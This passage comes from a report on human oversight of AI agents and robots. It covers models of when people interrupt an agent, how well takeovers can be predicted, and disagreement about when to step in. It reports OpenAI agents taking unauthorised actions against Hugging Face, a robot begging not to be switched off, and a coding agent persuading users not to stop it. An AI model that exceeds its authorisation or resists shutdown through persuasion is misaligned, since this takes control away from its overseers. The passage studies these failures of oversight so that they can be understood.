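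The researchers trained a separate program to a high level on each task and used it to estimate the value of every action. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8–69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the human took control.

In the running example, suppose the user makes a mistake in 30% of her interventions, and each mistake takes her 10 minutes to fix. The average value of interrupting then falls from −2 minutes to −5, and the threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.30. A user who doesn't know how often her interventions fail will interrupt too readily, like the confident novices in the tunnels.

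The reference program may underrate people's actions because it values them by its own way of doing the task. A person might grasp an object from the other side and still succeed. *Q-OIL* attributes part of the gap between human corrections and the robot's final behaviour to such differences in strategy. People also took over in the middle of a failing attempt, using a simplified controller. Their actions were closer to the program's when they demonstrated the task from the start.

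#### How well progress predicts an interruption

The study compared three ways to predict when a person would take over. The first uses how bad the robot's current action is, as in a simple threshold model. The second uses whether the situation has improved over the last several steps. The third predicts takeovers at random, at the same rate as the participants intervened.

| Predictor | Share of its predictions that are right | Share of interventions it finds |
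|---|---|---|
| Current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Recent progress is the best of the three predictors, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicts do not happen. People intervened at about 8.4% of steps, while it would predict an intervention at roughly 29%. An agent that asked for help at every predicted intervention would ask more than three times as often as people stepped in.

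The study's instructions may have strengthened the link between the robot's progress and people's interventions. *Q-OIL* describes its participants as intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were told to intervene in those cases, the link partly reflects their instructions. People interrupted Claude Code because the agent was slow or stuck in 17% of interruptions, which suggests that the link also exists outside the laboratory, though other reasons are more common there.

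#### Disagreement about when to step in

Even a better predictor might soon reach a limit, because people disagree about when an interruption is necessary. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) looked for software triggers that match human judgement of when to stop a coding agent. Three annotators marked the same run using the same written criteria and barely agreed with one another. The triggers also performed poorly, but the paper concludes that a program can't be expected to match a target that trained people can't reproduce.

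A threshold model predicts some disagreement. Two people with the same belief about an agent will stop it at different moments if one expects much longer repairs than the other. Shared criteria should reduce such differences, unless they leave the stakes unspecified. A developer who collects labels for a predictor could therefore ask annotators for the probability of divergence and the likely damage separately, instead of asking only whether to interrupt.

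### When people fail to interrupt

Supervisors can fail to stop an agent because they don't know what it is doing. OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July 2026. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the actions ended, that its agents were the likely source.

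Watching closely is not always enough either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a large bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed into it while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits.

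The drivers seem to have met all but one of the three requirements for monitoring that Gaube and colleagues list: they did not interpret what they saw correctly. They seem to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle, as it had dealt with everything else for half an hour. In the terms of a fitted model, they assigned a low probability to failure, and by the time the evidence had changed that estimate, a takeover came too late. A checker that measured only whether they were looking would have counted them as attentive.

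The agent's own behaviour can also make people reluctant to stop it. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interaction partners from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), people worked with a small humanoid robot and could then choose whether to switch it off. For some of them, the robot objected and begged to stay on. Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left it on, and the others took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot stayed silent.

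Leaving the robot on harmed nobody, so those 13 people made no mistake by the standard of the threshold formula. The experiment shows that a machine can make stopping it more socially uncomfortable, which raises the user's threshold. Both studies from 2018 used systems that predate today's language-model agents. A coding agent can object more persuasively, by giving technical reasons that the user can't easily check, but the payoff tables used so far assume that the agent cannot change c.
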